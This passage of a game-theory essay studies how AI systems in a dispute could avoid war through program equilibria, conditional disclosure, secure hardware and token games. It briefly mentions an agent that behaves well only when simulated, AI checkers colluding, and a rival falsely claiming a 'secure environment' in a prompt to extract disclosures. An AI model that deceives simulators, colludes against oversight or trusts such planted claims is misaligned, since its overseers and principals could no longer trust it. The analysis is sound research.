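        other, given the text of TREATY, honours the result
    if there is one:
        honour the simulated result
    else:
        attack
```

The simulation-based version replaces the search:

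```
TREATY(other):
    with probability 0.01:
        honour the simulated result
    otherwise:
        run other on the text of TREATY
        do what it did
```

Suppose A submits either one of these programs or Tennenholtz's copy-matching program, and B submits an exact copy of A's program, an equivalent program written differently, or a program that always attacks.

| A's program | Exact copy | Equivalent, different wording | Always attacks |
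| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy-matching | 60, 40 | 45, 25 | 45, 25 |
| Proof-based | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 45, 25 |
| Simulation-based | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 44.8, 25.2 |

A proof-based program and a simulation-based one can also cooperate, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses, so the two sides don't have to agree on a method. The proof-based program can prove that if it honours the deal, the simulation-based one will copy it. Löb's theorem then lets it prove that the other program will honour the deal, so it does too.

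The same program could make a winner-takes-all procedure work without the penalties it needed earlier. Suppose A and B submit their programs before a lottery that gives A the whole resource with probability 0.6, and each program attacks unless it finds a proof that the other will honour the result whoever wins. If B's program would attack after losing, A's program finds no such proof and attacks at once, which leaves B with 25. B gets 40 on average if its program would hand over the resource after losing, so B does better to submit that program. But this works only if B can't replace the program after losing the lottery, because B would then rather fight than comply.

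### Which outcomes become possible

Peace on agreed terms is one of many outcomes that such programs can sustain. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any two-player game, there is a set of conditional commitments whose equilibria produce every feasible and individually rational payoff. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some joint plan, which may use a lottery, produces it on average. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the other tries to minimize its payoff. Such results are called folk theorems, after a similar one for repeated games. The commitments are voluntary, meaning that a player can always decline to make one and play the original game.

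Tennenholtz had already proved a version in which each program can randomise, but only independently of the other. Kalai and colleagues show why that isn't enough with a game in which each player fights or relinquishes. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A fair lottery over who relinquishes gives each player 5 on average. If they randomise separately with the same odds, each averages at most about 3.1, because sometimes both fight or both relinquish. The commitments in the theorem therefore include the kind of lottery that the two countries with the holy site needed, which the players control jointly so that neither can tilt the draw.

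In the running example, A can secure 45 and B can secure 25, which are their values of war. If the programs can choose any division of the resource, every division that gives A between 45 and 75 is an equilibrium. This is Fearon's bargaining range. By the theorem, A and B could bind themselves to any deal in the range, but the theorem gives them no way to choose among these deals.

Letting programs read each other's code also allows equilibria that nobody would design. Suppose A's program launches a surprise attack one time in five, B's program always honours the 60/40 division, and each attacks if the other side submits any other program. A gets 61 on average and B gets 33. B accepts this because the alternative is a war worth 25 to it. War is still an equilibrium too, because if B's program always attacks, A can do no better than attack. Oesterheld told AXRP that he has mixed feelings about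 folk theorems because they allow many very bad outcomes. The more equilibria there are, the harder it may also be to coordinate on one.

Simulations give some evidence about which equilibrium would emerge if programs competed over time. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, one with full cooperation, one with cooperation 11/18 of the time and one with none. They then simulated populations in which the programs that earned more became more common. Every population ended up fully cooperative, as did 97.5 percent of populations when the library had ten programs. This is encouraging, but two AI systems on the verge of a war choose their programs once, without many earlier rounds to learn from. A Prisoner's Dilemma also has only one way for both players to cooperate, so the experiment doesn't show whether A and B should settle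 on 50 or 70. If A's program accepts only 70 and B's accepts only 50, they still fight.

### How much the parties have to know

All these results assume that each side will run the code it shows, which is hard for a rival to confirm. The exchange of code also has to finish before either side can strike, because a party that attacks while the other is still reading gets the benefit of surprise.

The programs also have to be simple enough to analyse. Duclaux and colleagues' programs are only a few lines long, but they still call the search for proofs computationally impractical. They worked out the results mathematically instead of running the programs. Proving what a large neural network will do in a crisis would be far harder. Simulation is more promising because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it can handle programs that are hard to interpret. But B would have to give A a working copy of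 the system that decides whether to attack. That system must also be unable to tell A's simulation from the real decision, or it could honour the deal whenever it is simulated and then break it in the real crisis.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about this problem. Suppose each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action it prefers. Then the only outcomes that programs can reliably sustain (without randomising over which program to submit) are the equilibria of the original game, which in the running example means war. Partial information can still help if it reveals something about what a program will do. In their experiments, programs saw only a probability distribution over which opponent they faced. More informative distributions generally led to more cooperation, except in a few narrow ranges where the programs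 knew very little. (Duclaux and colleagues regard this as a warning, because they are worried about AI systems that collude when they are supposed to check each other.)

Finally, each party has to know what war is worth to the other. Suppose B has the secret weapon from the earlier example, which makes war worth 45 to it. B rejects the 60/40 division and submits a program that always attacks. A's program finds no proof of compliance, and they fight. An even division would have given each side 50, which is more than either gets from that war. A can learn from B's program that B will attack, but not necessarily what B would have accepted instead. If the code does reveal the weapon, B has the same reason for hiding its code as it had for hiding the weapon.

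## Revealing military secrets only in exchange for a commitment

A party with a secret weapon could reveal it only to a rival that has committed not to exploit the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies what agents could achieve if their disclosures could depend on each other's commitments.

To see what such disclosures are worth, suppose this time A has the secret. A would win a war with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. Only A knows which it is, and B thinks the two are equally likely. War is worth 65 to a strong A and 25 to a weak one. B makes a single offer, and A either accepts it or fights.

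If B offers 65, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 35. If B offers 25, a weak A accepts and B keeps 75, but a strong A fights and B gets only 5 from the war. Offering 25 gets B 40 on average, so B does that, and war follows half the time.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, a workshop version of the same work, give the general condition, which comes from an earlier model of war. B gambles on the low offer if its probability that A is strong is below

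(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c_A + c_B)

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak A's chances of winning and the c's are the costs of war. Here that is 0.4/0.7, or about 57 percent.

Now let A prove its strength at no cost. B offers a strong A 65 and a weak A 25, and nobody fights. B's average rises to 55. (A strong A gets 65 with or without the proof, so B may have to promise it slightly more to make the proof worth the trouble.)

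### Why silence usually gives a weak party away

A weak A can't hide its weakness by refusing to prove its strength. Suppose A's chance of winning could be 40, 50, 60, 70 or 80 percent, all equally likely, and B offers a silent A what war would be worth to an A of average strength among those that stay silent. If all five kinds of A stay silent, the average is 60 percent and the offer is 45. An A with 80 percent can get 65 by proving its strength, and one with 70 percent can get 55, so both do. That leaves only those with 40, 50 or 60 percent silent, and the offer falls to 35. An A with 60 percent then does better by proving its strength, and after that so does one with 50 percent. Only an A with 40 percent stays silent, so B can infer its strength from its silence.

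Game theorists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom found it in a model of a salesman whose buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable to the product (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981). Grossman proved it independently the same year. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind it: everybody knows that the informed party has the information, and disclosing it costs nothing.

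The unravelling can also stop if B isn't sure that A is able to prove its strength, because A's silence might only mean that it can't prove it. This could easily happen between AI systems, since nobody yet has a reliable way to read a large neural network's abilities from its parameters. The second assumption fails whenever the proof itself does damage.

### When the proof exposes a weapon

Suppose a strong A owes its advantage to a secret weapon and can't prove its strength without showing it. Once B has seen the weapon, it can build a defence that cuts A's chance of winning to 0.5. War is then worth only 35 to A, so B offers 35. A strong A does better by staying silent and fighting, which is worth 65. Since a weak A also stays silent, B learns nothing from the silence. B offers 25 as before, and war again follows half the time.

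In DiGiovanni and Clifton's own example, the secret is a weak point rather than a weapon. A country has a strong or a weak army, and it is vulnerable in one of two places. Its rival could make a sneak attack on either place but doesn't risk guessing, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. Inspectors sent to assess the army would also find the weak point.

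Say that B gains 4 and A loses 10 if B strikes A's weak point, and B loses 6 if it strikes the wrong place. B would lose 1 on average by guessing. If an inspection showed that A was strong, B would offer it 65 but strike the weak point anyway. That would leave A with 55, so A prefers war. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect similar trouble between advanced AI systems. An agent may have no way to prove one fact about itself except by handing over its source code or all the parameters of its network, which could expose much else.

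If A could prove its chance of winning and nothing more, unravelling would work again. But being free to choose what to reveal doesn't always prevent war. In another of their examples, a village at the foot of a mountain has warriors camped somewhere above it, and warriors at higher camps are tougher. An attacker lands paratroopers where it thinks the camp is, while the village wants them to land as far up as possible. Villages with low camps gain by keeping quiet, because the attacker then guesses too high. In the equilibrium they describe, about 62 percent of the possible villages stay silent, the attacker demands everything, and the two sides fight.

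### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

DiGiovanni and Clifton's model lets the parties set the terms of disclosure before anyone discloses. The moves come in this order:

1. Each party learns its own private facts, which game theorists call its *type*.
2. Both parties submit a commitment device at the same time. The device determines whether the party discloses its type and what the party then does, and both can depend on the other side's device.
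3. A public random draw takes place, which the devices can use as a lottery.
4. Each device discloses its party's type or withholds it.
5. The devices act on whatever they have learned.

A party can withhold its type but can't disclose a false one.

The main theorem is that a pair of payoffs is an equilibrium of this game if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. These conditions adapt the ones in Kalai and colleagues' theorem to private information. The joint plan may now depend on everyone's true type, and each party must expect at least what it could secure if it knew its own type but learned nothing from the other side.

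The theorem's proof uses simple devices. Each one discloses its side's information and follows the plan if the other side has submitted the expected device. Otherwise, it withholds the information and punishes the other side. In the running example, a strong A must get at least 65, a weak A at least 25, and B at least 25 on average, which is what B would get by fighting an A of unknown strength. Any peaceful settlement within those limits is an equilibrium.

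Clifton and colleagues suggest one such settlement. If B has committed not to use A's secret against it, A discloses the secret and its strength. The two sides then hold a lottery, which A wins with the same probability that its disclosed strength would give it of winning a war. A strong A gets 80 on average and a weak A gets 40, in each case 15 more than before.

| Arrangement | Strong A | Weak A | B, on average |
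| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B always offers 65 | 65 | 65 | 35 |
| B offers 25 | 65 (war) | 25 | 40 |
| A proves its strength at no cost | 65 | 25 | 55 |
| Lottery at the disclosed odds | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Same lottery, with 5 points off A's odds | 75 | 35 | 45 |

The plain lottery gives B only what it already expects from the risky offer, so B has no reason to sign. A could lower its own odds by five points, so that everyone gains at least 5. Or A could bind itself to fight unless B signs, so that refusing leaves B with a war worth 25 on average. The theorem relies on such threats.

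B's commitment has to be stronger than it would be without the disclosure. If B loses the lottery to a strong A and knows nothing about the weapon, war is worth 5 to it, so a penalty just above 5 makes it comply. Once B knows how to counter the weapon, war is worth 35, and the penalty must be above 35. The same problem arises if they divide the resource 80/20. B would accept the 20 without a penalty if it hadn't seen the weapon, but after seeing it, B complies only if the penalty is above 15.

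A also has to prove its strength before it gets the better odds, because otherwise a weak A would claim to be strong. Forges (2013), whose theorem DiGiovanni and Clifton extend, allowed conditional commitments but no proofs, so her agreements also couldn't give anyone a reason to lie about their type. Peace is sometimes still possible under that restriction. Here A could commit to fight if offered less than 65, even when weak, and B would rather keep 35 than fight a war worth 25 to it on average. But if war reduced each side's payoff by only 8, a strong A would need 72, and B would prefer a war worth 32 on average to the remaining 28, so no agreement without disclosure could keep the peace in every case.

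Like Tennenholtz's copy-matching program, the theorem's devices work only with the exact counterpart they were designed for. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's program, which runs its opponent and copies it. Their version runs the other program, then discloses and keeps the deal if the other does the same. With a small probability ε, it discloses without this check, so the chain of simulations ends. A player who cheats can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 units.

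Each exchange with a rival that cheats carries roughly a 1 percent chance of revealing the secret without getting a commitment in return. That may be a small loss in an ordinary game, but a secret can't be taken back. A rival that could restart the exchange a hundred times would have about a 63 percent chance of getting the secret this way.

### Letting copies inspect each other

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from the code that holds its private information, so that a rival can read the agent's program without learning its secrets. If the code can't be separated, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code but can't act outside the box, and they report only what the original agents' devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

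The box could make B's commitment much easier to keep. Suppose the copies examine A's weapon and report only that A would win with probability 0.8. If B believes the report, war is worth 5 to B, and it will accept 20 out of 100 without any penalty. A has 80 and could expect 65 from war, so it complies too. B doesn't have to promise to leave the secret alone, because the copy that saw it never gets out. (The copies still have to agree on how to turn an arsenal into a probability, which was hard enough for the simulated war.)

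Both sides have to trust the box, and each has to trust that the copy inside is faithful. Before making its copy, A could erase its memory of a hidden army or plant a false memory of a weapon. Clifton and colleagues mention the general difficulty of verifying that a party has disclosed its actual private information. Simulating a complex agent to learn how willing it is to fight also uses resources. In the running example, ignorance leads half the time to a war that destroys 30 units, an average loss of 15, so the two sides together would spend at most 15 units on simulations.

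DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that their theorem assumes. They doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments, which may be implicit in a neural network's parameters, unless the agents' developers had deliberately coordinated.

### Hardware that shows and then deletes

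*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar to the secure box for inventors. (The name combines NDA, for non-disclosure agreement, with AI.) An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it but may take it without paying afterward, so the inventor shows nothing. In the proposed scheme, both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip that keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it runs. The inventor's agent reveals the invention there, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the payment. If either exits, the hardware deletes everything.

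If the invention is worth 100 with the investor's backing and 40 without it, the agents split the gain of 60 evenly, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the hardware is secure enough and the agents serve their owners faithfully. The scheme still works if the agents make some mistakes, because the investor's agent has a spending limit and the inventor's agent can refuse a low price.

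An investor who pays for an invention should receive it, but B wants the territory and has no claim to the weapon's design. A and B would therefore have to change one rule, so that the hardware deletes the design even after a deal and releases only the agreed division of the territory. The hardware can release a digital payment, but it can't carry out the division because it can't make an army leave.

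Stephenson and colleagues don't treat the hardware as unbreakable. They spread the secret across several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. The most valuable secret that this protects is

Φ = k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of detecting a provider's breach and C is the penalty. With p = 0.5, a single provider can protect a secret worth as much as the penalty, and three can protect one worth 21 times as much. (The inequality printed just before this formula doesn't lead to it, but the formula is correct if each colluder has an independent chance p of getting caught and one detection exposes the whole group.)

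Knowing how to counter A's weapon raises B's value of war from 5 to 35, so the secret is worth 30 to B in this dispute. A penalty of 30 on one provider would protect the secret at those odds. This works only if somebody can collect the penalty, and B may own the provider or control the country where it operates. Two parties on the verge of war can't rely on courts to collect it, as inventors can.

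A party could disclose less by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Stephenson and colleagues object that the recipient has to know which statements to ask about. B might get proof that A has 1,000 missiles but not think to ask whether they have any fuel, which an agent that can inspect the whole arsenal may notice. Even a single true statement can reveal a lot. During the Second World War, confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

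In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) apply the idea to war. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and lets others verify this; secure hardware would do the same for machines. In their scenario, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons, and the generals negotiate the result of the war and then forget what they saw. They cite a story from Borges, which they call apocryphal, about fifteenth-century Italian generals who compared their armies and decided which of them had lost.

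The generals mustn't forget too much. Suppose B's general has agreed to an 80/20 division because the inspection showed that A's weapon was very good. If B then forgets everything about the inspection, including its conclusion, it goes back to thinking that A's chance of winning is 60 percent on average. War then looks worth 25 to B and the deal gives it only 20, so B has a reason to break the deal. B has to remember that A was strong and trust that judgement without remembering the reason for it.

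Agents inside such hardware also have to believe that they are protected. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested this with ten language models, each playing an inventor's agent that answers an investor's questions. Another model scored their disclosure from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.303 when the models were told there was no secure hardware and 0.445 when they were told there was. It was only slightly higher, at 0.468, when they could also call a tool that confirmed the claim. When the tool reported that the check had failed, the average fell to 0.091, and all ten models disclosed less than when they were told about the hardware but had no tool to check it.

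The successful check affected models very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. An agent like Claude Sonnet 4.6 might do well in a negotiation between A and B, but one like GPT-4o would keep quiet about its strength and start the war the hardware was meant to prevent. The rise from 0.303 to 0.445 is also worrying, because a rival can write "you are in a secure environment" into a prompt without owning any secure hardware.

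Bottazzi and Park turned to this question after an earlier trial with Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. They expected protected negotiations to produce more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones. Neither experiment used real secure hardware. The disclosure experiment only told the models what a check had found, and a model may withhold an invention for reasons unrelated to perceived safety. A test in a real secure environment would be difficult to score because nobody outside could read the replies.

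## Playing a harmless game whose result decides the real one

Two sides can know everything about each other's forces and still disagree about how their dispute would end without a deal, because each may expect the other to back down. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each loses 9. If each driver expects to get 5, neither will accept a deal worth less, and no deal gives 5 to both.

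The drivers disagree about each other's choices, not about the crash, so a better simulation of the crash wouldn't help. Chicken has one equilibrium in which only the first driver dares, one in which only the second does, and one in which each dares one time in six. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) calls the choice among equilibria "unsolved and probably unsolvable". Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't work either, because each has a reason to claim that it will dare, whatever it expects (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*).

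A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how players settle a game that leaves each of them at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each can raise an army or send only its leader, and each can demand the desert or refrain. An army is worth having whatever the other country does, so both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and don't know what the commissions will do.

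The parliaments can still improve the outcome by telling their commissions to leave the army at home and treat a clash between two unarmed leaders as if it were the war. Each commission still chooses between demanding and refraining, with the same rewards as before. If the commissions would have gone to war, two leaders now argue in a desert instead. In every other case, the result is unchanged. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament has given the same one, and otherwise the commission sends the army. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program has this structure. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can sustain any safe Pareto improvement if the original game gives each side at least what it could have secured against a hostile opponent.

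A commission that cares about its own country and knows that the clash is harmless would always demand the desert. Bobbesia therefore has to be sure that Aliceland's commission dislikes the clash as much as it would a war. If the commission is an AI system, Bobbesia has to verify its goals.

### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this with a *token game*, a game of mere announcements whose result the players have committed to translate into real actions. Nobody has to change what anyone wants. In one of their examples, Player 2 has a third option in Chicken, which is to concede (Player 1's payoff comes first):

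| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 never concedes, because swerving is better for it whatever Player 1 does. But a concession would produce 8 units in total, while the best outcomes without one produce 6. The players can't get the 2 extra units by agreeing that Player 2 will concede and receive 4 in return, because a player who expects 5 will refuse 4.

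Instead they agree to play a game on paper. Each privately writes "Token Dare" or "Token Swerve", and they reveal the papers at the same time.

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token Dare | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Token Swerve | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff v in the original game (leaving out Concede) has become 0.5v + 2.5, which is halfway between v and 5. The players have committed to produce these payoffs with real actions and transfers:

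| Announcements | What the players then do | Player 1 pays Player 2 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dare, Swerve | Player 2 concedes | 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | Player 2 concedes | 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | Player 2 concedes | 4 | 4, 4 |
| Dare, Dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | 0 | −2, −2 |

Suppose the players would make the same choices on paper as on the road. A player who would have got 1 gets 3, one who would have got 3 gets 4, and one who would have crashed loses 2 instead of 9. A player who would have got 5 still gets 5. So a player who is certain of winning loses nothing by agreeing, and one with any doubt expects to gain. The players can therefore sign without discussing who would have swerved.

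The game isn't completely harmless, since two announcements of Dare still lead to a real crash five times in twelve. The players can't just cancel the crash. If two announcements of Dare gave each player 4, for example, announcing Dare would always be better than announcing Swerve. Both would announce Dare and get 4, which is the deal that a player expecting 5 had already refused.

### The same idea without transfers

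Some parties can't pay each other, or wouldn't trust a promise of payment. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give an example that needs only lotteries. Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each country's territory contains part of the seaway, and the rest is disputed. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, either with its navy or by an announcement.

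If only one country claims the other's territory, international outrage leaves it with −10 and the other with 10. Neither takes that risk, so both claim only the disputed part, which leaves a game of Chicken. If one country sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. If both only make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send their navies, they go to war and get −10 each.

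Control of the whole seaway is worth more than control of a part. If both countries claim all of it but only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other loses 1. This adds up to 7, compared with 5 when one country wins just the disputed part. The countries can use the difference in a token game that turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2:

| Announcements | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What the countries then do |
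| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navy, Announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | The first controls the whole seaway with probability 2/3, otherwise the second does |
| Announcement, Announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Joint control with probability 0.2, otherwise one country, chosen by a fair coin, controls the whole seaway |
| Navy, Navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Joint control or naval war, with equal probability |

(An earlier version, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), puts the last payoff at −5.5, which doesn't fit the formula. The published paper has −4.)

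### Does cheaper daring mean more daring?

In Chicken with Concede, a player who wants the highest average payoff should dare only if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six, whether the game is played on paper or on the road. On the road, a player who dares gains 2 if the other swerves (5 instead of 3) and loses 10 if the other dares (−9 instead of 1). On paper, it gains 1 or loses 5. Mutual daring is less harmful on paper, where each player gets −2 instead of −9, but this doesn't change when a player should dare, because the gain from daring is also halved.

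So neither player has a new reason to dare, as long as it doesn't expect the other to behave differently. That it won't is an assumption. Safe Pareto improvements of this kind rely on two:

- Players never choose an action if another is better for them whatever the others do, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
- Players treat games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if each player's payoffs in one become its payoffs in the other when multiplied by a positive number and added to a constant.

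The assumption about bad actions allowed the players to ignore Concede when they considered what would happen without the token game. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly, which is a serious restriction for AI agents that can bind themselves. Without the token game, Player 2 might have offered to concede in return for 4, and Player 1 might have agreed. If they play the token game instead and both announce Dare, each loses 2 when it could have had 4. The parties therefore need to be able to commit to the results of the token game but have no other way to commit that would have changed the original game.

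One objection to the assumption about structure is that names and surroundings affect how people play. For example, two armies can use a coastline as a focal point, but they can't if the game is played on slips of paper. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context should count as part of the game. Two games with different contexts then have the same structure only if the players carry the context over, for instance by naming the announcements after the real actions.

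Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that the two assumptions are consistent with each other. They imagine that each representative owns a book with one page for every possible game structure and a recommended move on each page. To play a game, the representative crosses out the bad actions, finds the page with the same structure and makes the recommended move. Representatives like this satisfy both assumptions, even if their books differ and they often crash. But nobody knows whether a trained AI system chooses in a similar way. Its developers could test it on pairs of games that differ only in names and scale, but a rival would have to trust the results.

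Moving a conflict onto paper can also change the players' payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers play Chicken to win their friends' admiration for taking a real risk. Likewise, a state that writes "Navy" on a piece of paper shows its other rivals less resolve than one that sends ships. If part of the payoff of 5 came from a reputation for resolve, the state wouldn't get that part by playing the token game.

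If the assumption about structure fails, the improvement is no longer guaranteed. Two players who would have swerved on the road but announce Dare on paper lose 5 each, because they get −2 instead of 3. On average, though, players can dare somewhat more often on paper than on the road and still benefit. Suppose each would dare one time in six on the road, for an average of 2.67. If they dare just as often on paper, they average 3.83, and their average stays above 2.67 until each dares on paper about 47 percent of the time.

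Private information causes a smaller error. Suppose Player 2 would really lose only 5 in a crash, and Player 1 doesn't know this. On the road, Player 2 should dare if it thinks the chance that Player 1 will dare is below 25 percent. When they play on paper with the agreed lottery, the threshold is about 23 percent. The two games then have nearly the same structure, but the guarantee requires their structures to be identical.

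### When such a game exists

Both examples depended on an outcome that the players wouldn't have reached by themselves and that was worth more in total than the ones they would have. In a dispute over a fixed prize, there may be no such outcome. Suppose A and B are bargaining over the resource worth 100, and each can press its claim or hold back:

| | B holds back | B presses |
| --- | --- | --- |
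| A holds back | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |
| A presses | 70, 30 | 45, 25 |

If both press, they fight the usual war. This is also a game of Chicken, but no token game improves on it, with or without transfers. The three peaceful outcomes already divide all 100 units between the two sides, so raising one side's payoff would lower the other's. A's payoffs of 50, 60 and 70 therefore cannot change. The only rule of the form mv + b that keeps those three payoffs unchanged also keeps A's war payoff at 45, and the same is true for B, so the token war has to be exactly as bad as the real one.

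A and B can get around this with the help of an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the players commit to an efficient outcome whatever they announce, and use payments to reproduce the payoffs of the original game. Here A and B would always divide the resource 60/40. If only one of them announces that it presses, the other pays it 10. If both do, nobody fights, but each pays 15 to the outsider, which leaves them with 45 and 25, as after a war. A and B sell the outsider the right to these last payments in advance and split the price. An outsider who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that both will press should be willing to pay up to 6 for that chance of receiving 30. Each player is then up to 3 better off than in the original game, whatever they announce.

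This is the reverse of insurance, since the parties receive money at the start and pay if things go badly. The outsider takes an ordinary gamble and needs an estimate of how A and B will behave, but A and B don't need one. Under mild conditions, the scheme works for nearly every game in which some outcomes are worth less in total than others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three safeguards:

- A and B make no other commitments before the sale, because otherwise they could raise the price by committing to be aggressive.
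- The buyer can't influence how they play.
- The price stays secret until they have played, so that neither side learns from it what the buyer expects.

If nobody is willing to estimate the odds, two pairs of rivals in separate disputes could swap these rights instead of selling them.

When the players can use lotteries or transfers, a standard method called linear programming can find a token game, or show that none exists, in a time that grows moderately with the size of the payoff table. Working out new goals for representatives, as the parliaments did, is much harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether new goals can produce an improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large game. Two AI systems in a real dispute would probably have more trouble agreeing on the payoff table.

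To find out how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 (350,000 in all), with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested both transfers and "burning", in which players can destroy some of their own payoff. The right-hand column below excludes games in which only one player could ever gain.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games where both can gain |
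| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed settlement | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One fixed settlement, with transfers | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New goals for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| New goals, with transfers | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game, with transfers | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with transfers do far better than everything else in the first column, but most of their advantage disappears in the second. In 33 percent of games, they can help only one of the players. The other player has no reason to sign or to refuse, and the token game can't reward it for signing without changing the structure of its payoffs. If both sides have to gain, token games with transfers are only slightly ahead of new goals with transfers, though they still don't require anyone to verify a representative's goals.

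Random games also aren't a sample of real disputes. A dispute over a fixed prize, like the one between A and B, allows no improvement of this kind, but the improvement might be large in a dispute where the sides could create something valuable together.

If several token games are available, the players have to agree on one. In Chicken with Concede, they could add 1 to every payoff instead of moving it halfway to 5. A player who is sure of winning prefers adding 1, because it gets 6 instead of 5. A player who expects to swerve while the other dares prefers the halfway move, because it gets 3 instead of 2. One who fears a crash prefers that move much more strongly, because it would lose 2 instead of 8. The players are bargaining again, but if they fail to agree, they lose only the improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a real conflict of this kind in 8.4 percent of the random games when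 token games included transfers, compared with 3.2 percent for plain token games. Transfers give the players more to disagree about because they can divide the gains in more ways.

### Checking afterwards what the other side did

The parliaments' plan required each country to know what the other's commission wanted. In a token game, a player only has to see what the other announces and then does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a commitment *ex post verifiable* if the other players or an outside observer can detect a breach from the players' actions. B can see whether A's ships stayed in port or whether a payment arrived without reading A's source code. This works for human governments as well as machines, because the players can make their own decisions and keep their reasons private.

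The players need to choose their announcements without seeing each other's. If they can't meet to turn over pieces of paper, each can send its announcement in encrypted form and reveal the key later, using a scheme that prevents the sender from changing the message in between. They can draw a lottery in a similar way. Each side secretly commits to a string of bits, and they combine the two strings by a fixed rule. If at least one side chose its bits at random, neither can control the result.

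If the two sides could also prove what they would have done without an agreement, they wouldn't need a token game. Whenever A and B would both have pressed, they could divide the resource 60/40 instead of fighting. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such improvements exist whenever the players might otherwise reach a wasteful outcome. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build such replacements into programs and call this renegotiation. But proving what you would have done usually means revealing how you decide, and token games were meant to avoid that kind of transparency.

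To deter a breach, someone must be able to punish it as well as detect it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the punishment could come from courts or from the loss of a good reputation. In another of their examples, a contract lawyer promises her social circle that she won't slip loopholes into an agreement with a friend. The friend then stops insisting on a very simple contract, and both do better, because breaking the promise would harm her reputation more than the loopholes would benefit her. Two AI systems on the verge of war may have nobody who could punish them, and punishment may come too late for the victim of a surprise attack.

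The penalties for breaking the deal have to be large compared with the stakes. In the seaway dispute, the country that loses the draw has to let the other take the whole seaway, including the loser's own part, which leaves the loser with −1. If the loser breaks the deal and claims only the disputed part, the other country gets the blame for trying to take too much, and the loser gets 10. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed 11, the difference between the two payoffs.

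It is even harder to make the countries carry out the war. If both announce Navy and the coin lands on fighting, each stands to lose 10, so both would rather call the war off and share the seaway, and neither would object. But if they expect to call it off, they have much less to lose by announcing Navy than the token game's rules imply, and they no longer have a reason to play it as they would have played the original. To preserve that reason, somebody would have to punish them for making peace.

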